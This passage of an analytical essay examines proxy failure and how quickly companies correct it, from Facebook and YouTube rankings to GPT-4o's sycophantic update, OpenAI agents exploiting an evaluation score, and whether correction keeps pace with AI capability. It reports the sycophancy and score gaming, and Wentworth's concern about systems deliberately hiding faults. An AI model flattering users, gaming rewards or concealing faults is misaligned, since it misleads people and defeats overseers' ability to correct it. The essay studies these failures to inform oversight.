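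| YouTube | watch time | after 2012, exact date unknown | by 2015 | surveys from 2016 or 2017; borderline videos from January 2019 | false videos that satisfy their viewers and escape classification |
| GPT-4o | reward that included user ratings | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 27 to 29 April 2025 | the training method, until revised |
| OpenAI's agents | evaluation score | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | training pause announced 18 August 2026 | – |

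These cases are not a random sample. Facebook's delays are public because internal documents reached journalists, and OpenAI chose to publish its own account. Companies seldom announce failures they prevent before launch, and failures nobody has noticed have no recorded dates. The average delay in the table would therefore be a poor guide to how long correction usually takes.

The dates also do not show how large the gap was, because the companies seldom measured the intended objective. Facebook wanted to improve well-being, but it surveyed users about the quality of the feed. Without repeated measurements of x, nobody can estimate the growth rate a or the correction strength k from these histories, or tell whether a delay was close to the limit in the delay condition.

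Before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Hagey and Horwitz cite a finding that the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook changed its ranking during that period, but the constitutional crisis could have made people angrier on its own. Facebook's spokesman likewise argued that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Randomly assigning users to different rankings would separate the ranking's effect from these other causes, at least if users in different groups do not influence each other much.

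### The proxy treadmill

At both Facebook and YouTube, people who posted content changed their behaviour to suit the ranking. Until 2020, Facebook gave a comment containing only a full stop the same weight as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. When YouTube stopped relying on clicks, uploaders gained less from misleading titles and more from videos that held people's attention.

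John and colleagues argue that this happens wherever somebody rewards or selects agents using an imperfect proxy, because the agents are under pressure to find easier ways of raising it. A regulator, meaning whoever sets the proxy, may then revise it, and the agents adapt to the revision. They call this cycle the proxy treadmill. They stress that proxies often fail only in part, so the cycle need not end in collapse, but a correction that works today may later stop working.

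A simple model shows how the pace on each side matters. Suppose each revision removes the gap completely, and agents then learn to exploit the new proxy so that the gap climbs back towards a maximum G:

x(t) = G(1 − e^(−rt)).

Here r is how fast agents learn, and t is the time since the last revision. With a revision interval of δ, the average gap is

G(1 − (1 − e^(−rδ))/(rδ)).

If agents need about nine months to learn (r = 1/9 per month), the average is 68% of G with revisions every 27 months, 37% with revisions every nine months and 15% with revisions every three months. If agents learn twice as fast, the average with revisions every nine months rises to 57%, and the regulator has to revise twice as often to bring it back to 37%.

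John and colleagues published their article with replies from other researchers. Pernu's objection that one group's failure is another's success fits this case, because the ranking worked for a political party that gained readers by attacking its opponents. In *Dynamic Diversity Is the Answer to Proxy Failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) question whether a better proxy is the right remedy and argue that a varied and changing population of agents limits the damage. This is plausible if the agents pursue different proxies, so that one error does not affect them all. Merely adding measures may achieve much less. Facebook could use more than 10,000 signals, but it combined them into a single score for each post, and publishers could still concentrate on the signals with the greatest weight.

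### Corruption that settles

Some institutions keep a proxy for decades even though nearly everyone in them knows its faults. Scientists complain about publication counts yet continue to compete on them. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) models how such a system can settle at a stable level of corruption, meaning effort directed at the proxy at the expense of the goal.

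In the model, the proxy and the societal goal are two directions separated by an angle. The cosine of this angle, i, is the information in the proxy, which measures how much a unit of effort aimed purely at the proxy contributes to the goal. At 60°, i = 0.5, so even a fully corrupted practice is half as useful as an honest one. At 90°, a fully corrupted practice contributes nothing to the goal, and at 120° it does harm.

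At each step, agents choose how much effort to put in. They want to stay ahead of their competitors on the proxy but also have some intrinsic motivation to serve the goal. Agents who perform poorly on the proxy may then drop out, and copies of successful ones replace them, with small random changes to their practices. A laboratory that publishes many weak papers can therefore spread its methods even if no scientist decides to lower their standards.

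According to Braganza, any proxy-optimised system is likely to approach a level of corruption set by the information in the proxy and the strength of intrinsic motivation. More intense competition mainly changes how strongly agents are pushed towards that level. Competition also has benefits, and effort is greatest when competition is moderate.

A simplified calculation without selection shows why both motivation and the quality of the proxy matter. Suppose agents choose the direction of their work and give the goal half as much weight as the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the goal is 60°, their best compromise lies 19° from the proxy, and each unit of effort yields 0.76 units of the goal, compared with 0.5 for agents who care only about the proxy. If a better proxy reduces the angle to 30°, the yields rise to 0.94 and 0.87 respectively. Motivation adds much less when the proxy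 is good because there is less to correct.

Braganza's model keeps the proxy fixed, so it describes the level of corruption between revisions, whereas the treadmill describes the revisions. The model also defines the goal as including only what individual agents already know about, so it leaves out harms they don't know about. A publisher on Facebook, for example, might know that a post is inflammatory without knowing what thousands of similar posts do to politics. Braganza suggests measuring corruption with quantities that play little part in the competition, such as whether a scientific result can be reproduced, because these stay informative as long as nobody rewards them much. NAEP had this role in Texas.

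### Trial and error with more capable systems

Social media companies could repair their rankings after the harm had begun. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) considers when this approach fails. He argues that if people can see the problems in an AI system and try again, they will probably fix them. The danger therefore lies in situations where this loop fails, and he thinks alignment research should concentrate on those.

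The feedback loop fails if capability jumps so quickly that the first serious error cannot be corrected, or if a system deliberately hides its faults. Wentworth also worries about a more ordinary failure, in which designers may not know what to look for and training on human approval rewards answers whose faults people do not notice. This makes the problem Wiener warned about harder, because criticism may not arrive even after the task is finished.

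Paul Christiano makes the opposing case in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky rather than to Wentworth. Christiano accepts that people may have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but says they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures, because weaker systems may show the same problems while the consequences are still manageable.

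GPT-4o offers some support for both Wentworth's and Christiano's arguments. Approval ratings rewarded a fault that the approval-based trial did not detect, as Wentworth would expect. But people could see the fault within three days, and OpenAI learned, before it had a more powerful model with the same flaw, that it needed a test for sycophancy. Christiano's argument also depends on the lesson applying to stronger systems and on developers acting on it. Facebook had early evidence but still took almost two years to make a limited change.

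### Whether correction keeps pace with capability

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate by how long those tasks take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) both put the doubling time for task length at about four months. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

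If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 3% in the five days OpenAI took to withdraw its update, and by about 38-fold in the 21 months between Facebook's surveys and its first substantial correction. A company that took 21 months to correct a fault in an AI model would probably be applying the correction to a very different model.

Task length measures what a system can do, not how far it falls short of the intended objective, so the gap need not also double every four months. If the gap is proportional to task length raised to a power s, it doubles every 4/s months, which is every four months if s = 1 and every 16 if s = 0.25. If s is zero, the gap stays constant, and if s is negative, more capable systems have smaller gaps. Nobody has established a value for s, and it probably varies from one proxy to another. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes does not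 support the idea that performance on the intended objective always starts to fall sooner in more capable systems.

Capability growth also differs from self-reinforcement. If the gap grows because a developer keeps releasing stronger models, this raises the push v, and the developer can stop the growth and gain time for correction by delaying the next release. Slowing development does little if the gap grows because publishers are learning to exploit a ranking, since that gap continues to grow even when the software stays the same.

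In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was beginning across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Evaluators could help people notice problems sooner, and coordination would reduce how much the systems change before people respond. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

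Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed to Meta's decision to hold back one of its own models, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can wait when it finds a problem. President Trump opposed restraint more broadly and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press (2026).

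Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about whether companies will wait long enough if each decides for itself. Whether they will depends partly on what they would lose by waiting. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days when it had a good earlier version to offer, but Facebook refused to extend a correction that might lower engagement, its own measure of success. If companies agreed on a pace and rivals also kept to it, each could lose less to competitors by waiting. Such an agreement would not have removed Facebook's reason for refusing, which was that the correction might lower engagement among its own users.
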